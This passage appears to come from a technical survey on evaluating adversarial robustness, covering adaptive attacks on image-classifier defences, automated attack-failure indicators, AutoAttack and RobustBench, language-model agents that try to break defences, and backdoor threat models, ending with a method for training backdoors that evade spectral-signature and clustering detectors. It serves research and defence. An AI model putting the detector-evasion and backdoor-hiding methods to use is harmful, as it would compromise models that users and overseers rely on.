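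2. Find the parts that matter. One classifier combined four terms into a score for each class, but only one of them varied much between classes. An attack on that term alone reduced accuracy to below 5%.
3. Choose an objective that makes the attack easier. One detector looks for scores that react unusually to noise, and was reported to catch 71.4% of adversarial examples. Instead of pushing the wrong class's score as high as possible, Tramèr and colleagues copied all the scores of a genuine picture from another class. The detector then caught 17% at most, and none once the attack also allowed for the noise.
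4. Use a consistent loss function, one for which a higher value always means a stronger attack.
5. Try different ways of maximising the loss. If the gradient is misleading, an attack that only queries the model may work better.
6. Use a strong adaptive attack in adversarial training. A network trained on weak attacks may not withstand strong ones. ME-Net combined with adversarial training kept 32% accuracy, while adversarial training alone gives the same kind of network more than 40%.

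They warn against treating these attacks as templates. For any given attack, one can build a defence that stops it but is not robust.

### k-Winners-Take-All

Unlike most defences that hide their gradient, k-Winners-Take-All does so on purpose. In each layer, it keeps the k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. Suppose a layer produces 0.90, 0.80, 0.79 and 0.10, and k is 2. The layer passes on (0.90, 0.80, 0, 0). If a tiny change to the picture raises the third value to 0.81, the layer passes on (0.90, 0, 0.81, 0) instead. The next layer receives something quite different, and because this happens in every layer, the network's scores change abruptly even when the picture hardly changes.

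The paper that proposed the defence claimed 13.1% accuracy under attack for an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one, with ε = 8/255. It used gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps and adversarial examples made on a separately trained copy of the network. It called the latter the strongest kind of black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues disagree, because even two networks with the same design can differ greatly internally.

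They began with 400 steps of projected gradient descent. The loss went up and down erratically, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then plotted the scores for changes to the picture of up to 0.1%. The curve had flat stretches separated by sudden jumps. The gradient describes only the slope of the current stretch, not what happens after the next jump.

The attack estimated the average slope over a wider area, using 20,000 randomly altered copies of the picture. At that scale the jumps largely cancel out and the general direction becomes visible. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. The same kind of adversarially trained network keeps over 40% without k-Winners-Take-All, so the defence had made adversarial training much less effective. If the attack takes a fresh sample at every step, it needs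 two million copies per picture, which is feasible for a white-box attacker but would be hopeless against a service that counts queries.

### A detector with an inconsistent loss function

Tramèr and colleagues expected one of the thirteen defences to withstand attack, because its developers seemed to have done everything right. The defence trains a separate detector for each class to score how much a picture looks like a genuine member of that class. One version uses only the detectors, predicting the class with the highest score and rejecting the picture if that score is too low.

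The developers attacked this version by maximising the highest score among the wrong classes. In a simple example of what can go wrong, the picture is of a cat and the defence rejects anything that scores below 2.

| | Cat | Dog | Fox | Loss (highest wrong score) | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | cat |
| Change A | 7 | 5 | 4 | 5 | cat |
| Change B | 2.5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | dog |

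A loss function is inconsistent if an attack could maximise it and still fail, even though some permitted change would succeed. For example, an attack may choose change A over change B because A has a higher loss, even though only B fools the defence. This differs from the problem with k-Winners-Take-All, where the loss was suitable but its gradients were a poor guide to increasing it. With an inconsistent loss, more steps or better gradients may only take the attack further in the wrong direction.

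Tramèr and colleagues instead chose a target class t and maximised

h_t − max h_i, with the maximum over all classes i other than t

where h_i is the score for class i. With dog as the target, this gives −2 for change A and 0.5 for change B, so it is positive only when the defence predicts "dog". Once the value is safely above zero, the attack raises the dog score further so that the defence won't reject the picture. They ran the attack for each of the nine wrong classes and kept the best result.

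The other version of the defence uses an ordinary classifier to predict the class, and only that class's detector decides whether to reject the picture. The original attack fooled the classifier and then raised the highest score among all the wrong classes. If the classifier predicts "dog", raising the fox score does not help, because only the dog detector's score matters. Again, the remedy was to target a single class throughout the attack.

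For both versions, Tramèr and colleagues set the threshold so that the defence rejected 5% of genuine pictures. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11% for the version with a classifier, and from 55% to 37% for the version without one. Even 37% is below what ordinary adversarial training achieves, so the detectors were not worth the extra trouble.

An attack can succeed even with an inconsistent loss. Another of the thirteen defences takes a majority vote of three networks. Tramèr and colleagues knowingly attacked it with an inconsistent loss, which averaged the three networks' probabilities even though fooling two networks would have been enough. The attack still reduced accuracy to 1.5%.

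### Automatic warnings

All this advice leaves researchers to notice for themselves that an attack isn't working. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, say that most have neglected it because it is hard to apply systematically. They propose six automatic warnings for attacks that use gradients:

| Indicator | When it gives a warning |
|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or the software can't compute it |
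| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at points extremely close to the picture |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later picture that isn't one |
| Incomplete optimisation | The loss was still improving noticeably in the last ten steps |
| Transfer failure | The result fools a simplified copy of the defence but not the defence itself |
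| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no perturbation budget |

The second indicator measures the loss L₀ at the picture and the losses L₁ to L₁₀₀ at a hundred random points nearby, then averages |L₀ − Lᵢ|/L₀. The average was about 0.02 on an ordinary network and about 0.41 on k-Winners-Take-All. The fourth indicator divides the improvement in the last ten steps by the total improvement and gives a warning if the ratio is 1% or more. If an attack improved its loss by 4 in total and by 0.4 in the last ten steps, the ratio is 10%, so the attack needs more steps.

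Pintor and colleagues found the "silent success" bug in the projected gradient descent code of the four most-used Python libraries for adversarial examples, so many published robustness figures may be too high.

They tried the indicators on seven defences whose original evaluations were unsound, using 100 test images for each. Every defence triggered at least one indicator. After they fixed the evaluations, robust accuracies fell from 32–95% to 0–9%. Two other networks, whose evaluations were sound, triggered no indicators, but two networks are a small sample for estimating the rate of false alarms. They also tested three models outside image classification. The indicators found problems with an attack on a Windows malware detector, but none with attacks on an Android malware detector and a speech model.

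The highest repaired figure was 9%, for k-Winners-Take-All, and two indicators still gave warnings for some pictures. The warnings were accurate. The attack could be improved, since Tramèr and colleagues had reached almost 0% in a slightly different test.

The results for six well-regarded robust models are harder to interpret. On each model, a standard attack failed on at least two of ten pictures, even with no limit on how much it could change them. Pintor and colleagues conclude that the published evaluations are unreliable. The attacks clearly have a weakness, but no improved attack was tried on these models, so this experiment doesn't show whether their accuracy is overstated by one point or twenty.

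Most of the indicators check whether an attack is increasing its loss or whether it returns the best result it found, so an attack that smoothly maximises an inconsistent loss could pass them. The unconstrained attack is more likely to reveal the problem. Pintor and colleagues say that the absence of warnings doesn't rule out a stronger attack.

### Planting an adversarial example

When an attack fails, the tester usually can't tell whether there was anything to find. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, get round this by altering the defence so that an adversarial example certainly exists. If the attack can't find it, the attack is too weak. The 2019 checklist had already recommended trying new attacks on deliberately broken models. This test turns the idea into a standard procedure, which works like this for each test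 picture:

1. Generate some random pictures well inside the perturbation budget, and others exactly on its edge.
2. Keep the whole network except its last layer, and train a new last layer to tell the two groups apart. The original picture belongs to the first group.
3. If the new layer separates them perfectly, every picture on the edge is now an adversarial example. If it doesn't, skip this picture.
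4. Run the original attack on the altered network and record whether it finds an adversarial example.
5. Try about as many random pictures as the attack had steps, to see how hard the task was.

For the rounding classifier with a budget of 0.2, the point (0.5, 0.1, 0.2) is on the edge of the allowed region. Suppose the other group stays within 0.1 of the original input, so that x₁ never rounds to more than 0.4. A new last layer can then separate the two groups by checking whether the rounded x₁ is above 0.45. A static gradient attack that starts at the original input still has a gradient of zero, so it never reaches the planted example and fails the test. An attack that ignores the rounding when computing the gradient raises x₁ to 0.5 and passes. The task is also easy, since one random point in eight has a high enough x₁ and 20 random tries would succeed 93% of the time.

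Defences with a detector need two tests, and a good attack should pass both. In the first, the planted example must get past the detector. But the detector may rarely reject anything in this artificial task, so an attack that ignores the detector could pass. The second test therefore requires the attack to find an adversarial example that the detector rejects.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied their test to thirteen published defences, a different set from the thirteen in the 2020 study. The original attacks failed the test for eleven of them, while stronger attacks that broke those defences passed. Later attacks had already broken nine of the eleven. The other two are stronger evidence that the test is useful, because nobody had yet broken them. Zimmermann and colleagues then found serious problems in both evaluations and broke both defences.

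Passing the test is weaker evidence about an attack than failing it. The altered network has only two classes and a planted adversarial example, so an attack may succeed on it and still miss adversarial examples in the original network. The test also needs adapting if the network's last layer isn't a simple linear one, which may be hard or impossible for some designs.

### When can a researcher stop?

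A sceptic might say that the guidelines set researchers an endless task. Carlini and colleagues want them to imagine an "infinitely thorough" attacker, who will spend as long as it takes to find the best attack, but there is always another attack to try. The sceptic might add that researchers have little reason to do this well, since a successful attack on their defence would ruin their own paper.

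One reply is that researchers can stop when they have good reasons to expect little from further effort. Tramèr and colleagues had to make this decision about the defence with a detector for each class, which their attack had not reduced to 0%. They gave four reasons for stopping:

- The defence was simple and showed no sign of hiding its gradient.
- Its detectors responded to features that make sense to people, as other robust models do.
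- The attack was simple too, which left less room for mistakes.
- Doubling the steps to 200 and using ten random starting points lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point.

They admit that this isn't proof. The last reason would be particularly weak by itself, as their work on the diverse ensemble shows. Projected gradient descent stopped improving after 250 steps, with accuracy at 10%, and they needed repeated runs and a different attack to bring accuracy to zero. A plateau is better evidence when several unrelated attacks level off at about the same accuracy.

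Zimmermann and colleagues compare a defence to a theorem and its evaluation to a proof. A mathematician can reject a proof by pointing to a mistake in it, without showing that the theorem is false. Similarly, they argue, a reader should be able to reject an evaluation because its attack misses planted adversarial examples, without breaking the defence. This gives researchers an achievable task, which is to show that their attack finds adversarial examples when they exist.

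The test also partly answers the worry about motives. Anyone with the code can run it, so a reviewer doesn't have to trust that the researchers tried hard to break their own defence. But researchers with an unusual defence may have to design their own version of the test, and they might unintentionally make it too easy.

The objection about motives is harder to answer for the attack itself. Carlini and colleagues urge researchers to be sceptical of their own results, which is good advice but doesn't change what they stand to gain. More practically, they suggest that other people repeat the evaluation. They estimated in 2019 that only one paper re-evaluated existing defences for every ten that proposed new ones. That is less bad than it sounds, because one re-evaluation paper can cover ten or more defences. Still, the work seems to depend on a small group. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote the 2019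 guidelines, the 2020 study of thirteen defences, and the papers that proposed the six indicators and the test with planted examples.

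## Standard attack suites and leaderboards

Breaking defences one at a time takes a lot of expert work. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) proposed a standard test that anyone can run. They had found that even papers that tried to follow the 2019 guidelines could get their evaluations wrong. They blamed the lack of a procedure that works reliably without adjustment for each new defence.

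Many image researchers have settled on the same threat model, which makes a standard test possible. The attacker has full access to the classifier and wants any wrong answer. On CIFAR-10, the attacker may usually change each colour value by up to 8/255 (about 0.031). One program can attack every defence claimed to be robust under these rules, and readers can compare the results directly. Defences against other attackers, such as one who adds keywords to PDF files, need different tests.

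### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein's program, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with the same settings on every model:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy is projected gradient descent with an automatic step size. Cross-entropy is the usual negative-logarithm loss.
- Auto-PGD with the difference of logits ratio uses a different loss and aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB (fast adaptive boundary) looks for the smallest change that causes an error, again with nine target classes.
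- Square Attack uses no gradients. It makes up to 5,000 queries, trying random changes and keeping the ones that help.

In ordinary projected gradient descent, the user chooses the step size, whereas Auto-PGD adjusts it automatically. Auto-PGD starts with steps of 2ε and checks progress at fixed points, which in a run of 100 steps come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check increased the loss. It also halves the step size if the last check left it unchanged and the best loss hasn't improved since. After each halving, the attack restarts from the best picture found so far.

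Auto-PGD was only modestly stronger than ordinary PGD on average. On 43 models trained to resist ℓ∞ changes, average robust accuracy was 54.00% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 54.84% under the most successful of six ordinary versions of PGD.

The choice of loss could matter far more. Suppose a classifier gives a cat picture the logits 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for fox. The cross-entropy loss is about 0.14. Multiplying every logit by 100 changes none of the classifier's predictions, but the computer now rounds the loss and its gradient to zero, the same problem that defeated the early attacks on defensive distillation. Croce and Hein's alternative is

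−(z_y − max zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎), with the maximum over all classes i other than y

where z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. For the cat picture this is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, and it is still −0.5 after the multiplication. The value is positive only if the classifier gets the picture wrong. (AutoAttack uses a variant of the formula that aims at a chosen wrong class.) On one CIFAR-10 model with a clean accuracy of 81.30%, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left 79.67% robust accuracy, and with the new loss it left 41.16%.

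### Fifty models and the worst case per input

Croce and Hein tested more than 50 models from 35 papers. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one of the 49 deterministic models. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them and more than 30 for eight. For the exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher, and the original evaluation had used an attack with 180 restarts that needed much more computation. Croce and Hein also tested randomised defences, averaging the gradient over 20 runs, and robust accuracy was lower than reported in all nine results.

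These are the results for four CIFAR-10 models, listed by their developers. All figures are robust accuracies in per cent.

| Model | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, new loss | FAB | Square Attack | All four combined | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Wang and Zhang | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 | 66.9 |
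| Xiao and colleagues | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
| Pang and colleagues | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |

Three of the four attacks failed badly on at least one of these models. FAB left the accuracy of the model by Xiao and colleagues at 79.28%, the same as on clean pictures. Auto-PGD with the new loss was the most dependable, never more than 12 points behind the best attack on any model, but a tester can't know in advance which attack will fail on a new defence.

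The combined figure counts an input as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, as the 2019 guidelines recommend. If attack A fools a model on the first two of four inputs and attack B fools it on the third, robust accuracy is 50% under A, 75% under B and 25% in the worst case per input. If c(x, a) is 1 when the model still classifies input x correctly after attack a, and 0 otherwise, the two calculations are

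best single attack: min over a of the average over x of c(x, a)

worst case per input: average over x of the min over a of c(x, a)

The second can never be higher than the first, and Athalye and colleagues had already recommended it in 2018. An earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, averaged over attacks instead. Averaging would give 62.5% in this example, and every weak attack in the test would raise the defence's score.

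In the table, combining the four attacks lowers the best single result by about two points at most, so the main benefit of running them all is protection in case one or two fail completely.

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, not as the strongest possible attack. It adjusts its step size to each model, but it is a static attack because nobody redesigns it for each defence.

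### RobustBench

A common test makes a public ranking possible. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set one up in *RobustBench*, which *VanillaBench* (2026) calls the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness. An earlier site, RobustML, collected independent evaluations but ran no attack of its own, and people submitted evaluations too rarely to keep it up to date. RobustBench runs AutoAttack on every entry and adds outside evaluations to the results.

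Its main leaderboards assume a white-box attacker. The ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) and 4/255 on ImageNet. The ℓ2 budget is 0.5 on both CIFAR datasets. Separate leaderboards measure average accuracy without an attacker, on pictures with ordinary damage such as noise.

Three kinds of defence can't enter:

- Classifiers whose gradient is generally zero, such as those that round their inputs. They need an attack that replaces the rounding step, which is hard to standardise.
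- Classifiers that use randomness when making a prediction. Averaging gradients isn't always enough to attack them properly, and because their answers vary, even the definition of robust accuracy has to change.
- Classifiers that solve an optimisation problem for each input, as Defense-GAN does. Computing a gradient through this step is difficult or very expensive.

Croce and colleagues argue that such defences often make gradient attacks harder without becoming much more robust. They concede that the rules may bias the leaderboard, and promise to relax them if someone finds a reliable standard test. The bias is a considerable drawback, since the rules exclude every diffusion purifier that adds random noise, whether or not it works. But a ranking that mixed these defences with ordinary classifiers would probably favour the ones that AutoAttack tests least reliably.

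New entries also need a public paper and a copy of the trained model, so that the organisers can run the test themselves.

The leaderboard includes adaptive attacks through a separate column for the best known result. If someone finds an attack that lowers robust accuracy further than AutoAttack does, the leaderboard shows both figures. AutoAttack also gives a warning when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the three gradient attacks have finished, which automates one of the sanity checks from 2019.

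The rule came from the model by Xiao and colleagues, on which Square Attack lowered accuracy by over 10 percentage points more than the gradient attacks did. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack with 30 random starts instead of one, accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. In 2021 this model was the only entry with a warning.

In the same year, the top CIFAR-10 entry in the ℓ∞ ranking had 66.58% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 66.56% under the strongest known combination of attacks. The best entries all used variants of adversarial training. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) reports AutoAttack results for 20 CIFAR-10 models and 10 ImageNet models, mostly from RobustBench. The highest robust accuracy was 67.8% on CIFAR-10 and 53.9% on ImageNet. These are not official standings, because the tests used 1,000 images and only a selection of models, and the leaderboards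 may contain better entries.

The leaderboard lists no undefended models, so a reader can't see how much clean accuracy each defence gives up. *VanillaBench* adds undefended models and finds that the most recent robust models have come closer to their clean accuracy, but that a substantial gap remains, especially on CIFAR-100.

The collection of models is also useful for testing attacks. Researchers used to try new attacks on the same two well-known defences, including the one by Mądry and colleagues. By 2021 the best and second-best attacks on the Mądry CIFAR-10 model differed by 0.03 points, too little to show whether a new attack was better in general.

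### Robustness as a curve

A leaderboard with a fixed ε compares models at only one perturbation size. Biggio and Roli had recommended reporting a curve of accuracy against perturbation size, but AutoAttack has to run again for every value of ε, so a detailed curve takes a lot of computation.

Scionis and colleagues avoid this with minimum-norm attacks, which, like FAB, look for the smallest change that causes an error. Suppose the smallest changes found for four pictures are 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.08. Robust accuracy is then 50% at ε = 0.031 and 25% at ε = 0.06, and we can calculate it at any other ε from the same four numbers. If several attacks run on a picture, we use the smallest change that any of them finds, which is the per-input worst case again.

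They also control how much computation the suites use. A query here is one forward or backward pass through the network, so the query count measures the tester's computation, not how many requests a black-box attacker could send to a service. Their procedure starts with an empty suite and repeatedly gives more queries to the attack with the largest improvement per extra query. It produces three suites, with 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, and each larger suite contains the smaller ones. They built the suites using 17 models and tested them on 13 others.

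This is how the largest suite compared with AutoAttack on those 13 models. The ℓ1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels.

| Distance | Matched or beat AutoAttack over the whole curve | Matched or beat it at the standard ε | Average difference at the standard ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points stronger |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points stronger |
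| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points weaker |

The new suites are clearly better for ℓ2. For ℓ∞ at the standard ε, which RobustBench's best-known rankings use, AutoAttack was slightly stronger on average and needed at most 6,691 queries per image on these models. The results for whole curves are also somewhat biased towards the new suites, because Scionis and colleagues scored every attack by how close it came to the best results of their own pool, which did not include AutoAttack, and estimated AutoAttack's curve by drawing straight lines between ten values of ε.

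The case for curves holds whichever suite is stronger, because rankings change with ε even under a single suite. When Scionis and colleagues ranked models with AutoAttack at different values of ε, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places under ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places under ℓ∞. Only one pair of models swapped places under ℓ∞ above the standard ε, so most of the movement there must come from smaller values. The choice of distance made a larger difference. The CIFAR-10 model that came first under ℓ∞ was in the bottom half under ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2.

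To rank models without choosing an ε, Scionis and colleagues compare the area under each model's curve with the area for an imaginary model that does as well on each picture as whichever real model does best on it. This still involves a choice, since it gives every ε in the range equal weight. A model could gain from robustness to changes too large for any user to care about. Scionis and colleagues accept that the area hides where a model is strong, and advise users to look at the part of the curve that matters to them.

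The suites can save work when a new defence is poor. If its curve after 4,000 queries is below an established model's curve after 12,000, the tester can stop, because more queries can only lower it further. But the suites contain only white-box gradient attacks, so Scionis and colleagues warn that they won't give a faithful result for defences that obfuscate gradients. AutoAttack does include a gradient-free attack, Square Attack, for such cases.

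### A defence that AutoAttack overrates

The exclusion rules deal with defences known to confuse AutoAttack. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, examined a newer kind of defence that appears to satisfy all three rules. It pairs every real class with a dummy class, so a classifier for ten classes has 20 outputs. During training, the network learns to label clean cat pictures "cat" and adversarial ones "dummy cat". When the network is in use, the defence converts "dummy cat" back to "cat".

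An attack that tries to push some other output above "cat" will usually push up "dummy cat", because the network has learned to send adversarial pictures there. The attack has then achieved its objective, but the defence still gives the right answer. In this example the scores for all other outputs are low enough to ignore:

| | Cat | Dummy cat | Dog | Highest other score minus cat | Final answer |
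|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change A | 1 | 6 | 2 | 5 | cat |
| Change B | 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 0.5 | dog |

AutoAttack's objective scores change A higher than change B, although only change B fools the defence. Tramèr and colleagues found the same problem, an inconsistent loss function, in the evaluation of another defence. The remedy is to subtract the higher of the "cat" and "dummy cat" scores from the score of the best wrong class. Change A then scores 2 − 6 = −4 and change B scores 3.5 − 3 = 0.5.

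Yu and colleagues built their attack, DAWA, around this measure. It lowers the scores of both the true class and its dummy, with most of the weight on whichever is higher at that moment. The weight on the true class is

α = 1 / (1 + e^(−c(z_y − z_d)))

where z_d is the dummy's logit and c controls how sharply the weight shifts. With c = 2, for example, a true class that leads its dummy by 1 gets a weight of 0.88. A version that always attacked only the higher of the two was less effective.

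They tested three training methods with dummy classes on two datasets, at ε = 8/255:

| Training method | Dataset | AutoAttack | DAWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 58.61% | 29.52% |
| MART | CIFAR-10 | 50.18% | 39.83% |
| Consistency | CIFAR-10 | 57.18% | 31.32% |
| Standard adversarial training | CIFAR-100 | 25.20% | 10.55% |
| MART | CIFAR-100 | 27.44% | 17.33% |
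| Consistency | CIFAR-100 | 25.66% | 14.21% |

AutoAttack overstated robust accuracy by 10 to 29 points. More computation would not have fixed this, since AutoAttack used 4,900 steps and, on the first model, DAWA outperformed it after only three. The warning based on Square Attack may not help either because, according to Yu and colleagues, all of AutoAttack's components share the same flawed objective.

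Yu and colleagues say the defence exploits the standard test. This may not have been deliberate, since the paper that proposed dummy classes presents them as a way to ease the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Researchers who keep whatever scores well under AutoAttack can tailor a defence to it without intending to.

A standard suite can also miss adversarial examples even when a defence's developers test it carefully. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) presents a classifier that starts its internal calculations from random values. Under the version of AutoAttack for randomised defences, the classifier had 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Adversarial examples made on a separate, ordinary network reduced this to 70.59%. An attack that used no information about the classifier therefore did better than a suite with full access, which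 is one of the warning signs on the 2019 checklist.

Habibi and colleagues present the higher figure, 76.63%, as their headline result, although they acknowledge that it is not a worst case and that stronger adaptive attacks may lower it further. They compare it with 71.29% for DiffPure under the same protocol, but Kassis and colleagues had measured only 48.05% for DiffPure with corrected gradients.

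### Can a program design an adaptive attack?

A program that adapts its attack might break new defences that a fixed suite can't. Tramèr and colleagues disagree, writing in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot" be automated and always need careful tuning to the defence. Their evidence is that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they studied. That is a good argument against relying on one fixed attack, but it doesn't rule out a program that chooses between strategies.

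*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a program that searches for an attack suited to each defence by combining reusable parts of existing adaptive attacks, which its developers sorted into three groups. In tests on 24 defences, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on ten models, and did about as well or better on the rest.

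The two papers disagree less than they seem to. The 2021 paper concedes that fully automated methods can't find truly new attacks, because that takes creativity. Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences with known techniques, so a good enough library of pieces might have covered much of their work. But a search can't easily work out which pieces the library needs. For dummy classes, someone first had to notice that two of the outputs lead to the same answer. After that, adding a suitable loss function to the library is easy.

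Language models might supply some of that insight, since they can read a defence's code instead of searching a fixed list. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can break defences on their own. Their best-designed agent broke 75% of the defences written as exercises but only 13% of the real ones, which came from research code. An agent with a stronger language model broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences, so success on exercises did not reliably predict success on real defences.

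These results date from March 2025 and probably understate what later models can do. Even at 13%, "cannot" isn't literally true. But an agent that fails to break four out of five real defences can't show that a new one works, because it would probably fail whether or not the defence worked.

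## Threat models and adaptive attacks for backdoors

Because a backdoor attacker acts during training as well as afterwards, all three parts of the threat model change.

The attacker now wants the model to assign a chosen label to inputs with the trigger, and to have good accuracy on clean inputs so that the customer accepts it.

The attacker's knowledge is harder to specify, because someone who adds images to a training set can't know the model's parameters, which don't exist yet. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, therefore ask what the attacker knows about the clean training data, the model and its training algorithm, and the inputs the model will later receive. Knowing those inputs matters less for a backdoor than for some other kinds of poisoning, since the attacker can add the trigger to any input.

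As for capability, the closest thing to a perturbation budget is the poisoning rate, the share of training examples that the attacker may alter. At a rate of 1%, the attacker may alter 500 of 50,000 training pictures. The threat model should also say whether the attacker can change labels. In a clean-label attack they can't, so they typically plant the trigger in pictures that already belong to the target class, which can limit the poisoning rate. In CIFAR-100, each class makes up 1% of the pictures, so an attacker restricted to one class can poison at most 1% of the data.

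### Who controls what

Backdoor attackers differ mainly in which stage of the model's production they can reach:

| Attacker | What they can change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poisons some data | A share of the training examples | Someone who puts stickers on stop signs, hoping that photographs of them end up in a training set |
| Controls training | The data, the loss function and every training setting | A company that a customer pays to train a model |
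| Alters weights | The parameters of a finished model | Someone who breaks into a server and edits the model on it |

Defenders differ too. Cinà and colleagues sort more than 70 defences into six kinds, according to what the defender does:

| What the defender has | Possible defences |
|---|---|
| The training data and control of training | Remove suspicious examples, or train in a way that limits the influence of any one example |
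| The finished model, often with some clean examples | Look for signs of a backdoor, reconstruct the trigger, or repair the model |
| Only the inputs and the model's answers | Filter out inputs that seem to contain a trigger |

Cinà and colleagues use these assumptions to match defences to attacks. A customer who outsources training can't use a defence that alters the training algorithm, because the attacker runs the training. Cleaning the data first doesn't help much either, because the attacker can poison it again.

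They also match defences to types of trigger. A patch trigger covers a small part of the picture, a functional trigger alters the whole picture (by warping it slightly, for example), and a semantic trigger is something that belongs in the scene, such as sunglasses on a face. In 2022 they found no successful use of data cleaning against semantic triggers, or against triggers that the attacker had found by optimisation. A defender can use these matches to decide which defences to try, but can learn less from them about how well the defences work, because each match means that someone tested the defence on that type of attack, and the attack may have been static.

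### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Researchers measure the attacker's two aims separately. Clean accuracy covers the inputs without a trigger. For the others they use the attack success rate:

attack success rate = triggered inputs that get the attacker's label / all triggered inputs

For the yellow square on stop signs in the experiment by Gu and colleagues, it was 90.3%.

When a backdoor has a single target label, attack success rate should be measured only on inputs from other classes. Suppose a test set has ten equally common classes, the attacker's label is "cat", and the tester adds the trigger to every picture. A perfect classifier with no backdoor will still answer "cat" for the 10% of pictures that show cats, which gives an attack success rate of 10%. Other backdoors have no single target. If the trigger makes a digit classifier read every digit as the next one up, the label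 that counts as a success depends on the digit shown.

As with evasion, a defence can stop the attack by ruining the model, so the attack success rate means little without clean accuracy.

Attack success rate also measures the effect of only one trigger, planted in one way, whereas robust accuracy is meant to measure performance under the most damaging permitted change to each input. If the attack success rate is low after a defence has run, another trigger might still have survived.

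### An attacker who moves first

In evasion, an adaptive attacker acts after the defence is complete and can keep changing the input until the attack succeeds. A backdoor attacker usually plants the backdoor before the defender runs the defence on the poisoned data or the finished model, and may not be able to change the attack afterwards.

"Adaptive" therefore has to mean that the attacker knows the defence's algorithm in advance and designs the backdoor to evade it. The attacker can rehearse by running the defence on a copy of the model, but doesn't know which clean examples the defender will use, how the defence's random choices will turn out, or whether the defender will also run another defence. A backdoor that evades many detectors at once would help.

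Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, tried to build one. This is the paper that Oliynyk and colleagues cite, in its 2020 version, for the guidelines on backdoors. Many detectors rely on a network's internal values in one of its last layers, known as the latent representation of an input. In an ordinary backdoored network, a dog with the trigger and a real cat both come out as "cat", but for different reasons, and their representations tend to differ. Tan and Shokri tested three defences that look for this difference:

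- Spectral signatures takes all the training examples with a given label, finds the direction in which their representations vary most, and removes the examples that stand out along it.
- Activation clustering splits the representations for each label into two groups and checks whether one of them is poisoned.
- Pruning switches off the network's internal units one by one, starting with those whose average activity differs most between clean and triggered inputs.

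Their attacker controls training and adds a second network, the discriminator, which tries to tell from the representation whether an input has the trigger. The discriminator learns to minimise its own loss, L_D. Meanwhile the main network minimises

L(f(x), y) − λ · L_D( D(H(x)), B(x) )

Here H(x) is the representation, D is the discriminator, and B(x) is 1 if the input has the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. For triggered inputs, y is the attacker's label. The minus sign rewards the main network for confusing the discriminator, and λ sets the size of the reward. Suppose an input has the trigger and the discriminator assigns that a probability of 0.99. Its loss is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01. If the main network changes the representation so that this probability falls to 0.5, the loss rises to about 0.69. With λ = 10, this lowers the main network's objective by about 6.8, so the change is worthwhile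 even if it raises the classification loss, as long as the increase is smaller than that.

The trigger was a white square of 4 by 4 pixels in the corner of 5% of the training pictures. Tan and Shokri used two network designs, VGG and DenseNet, on CIFAR-10 and a collection of German traffic signs. These are the attack success rates after the defender had removed the suspicious examples and retrained:

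| Network and data | Spectral signatures, ordinary backdoor | Spectral signatures, hidden backdoor | Clustering, ordinary backdoor | Clustering, hidden backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.1% | 97.3% | 1.7% | 76.4% |
| DenseNet, traffic signs | 0.0% | 89.9% | 0.0% | 91.4% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.5% | 97.3% | 1.9% | 96.2% |
| VGG, traffic signs | 0.3% | 90.3% | 1.1% | 74.3% |

Tan and Shokri tested the defences under favourable conditions. They gave the spectral filter the share of target-label examples that were poisoned, and assumed that the clustering defence would always discard the right group.

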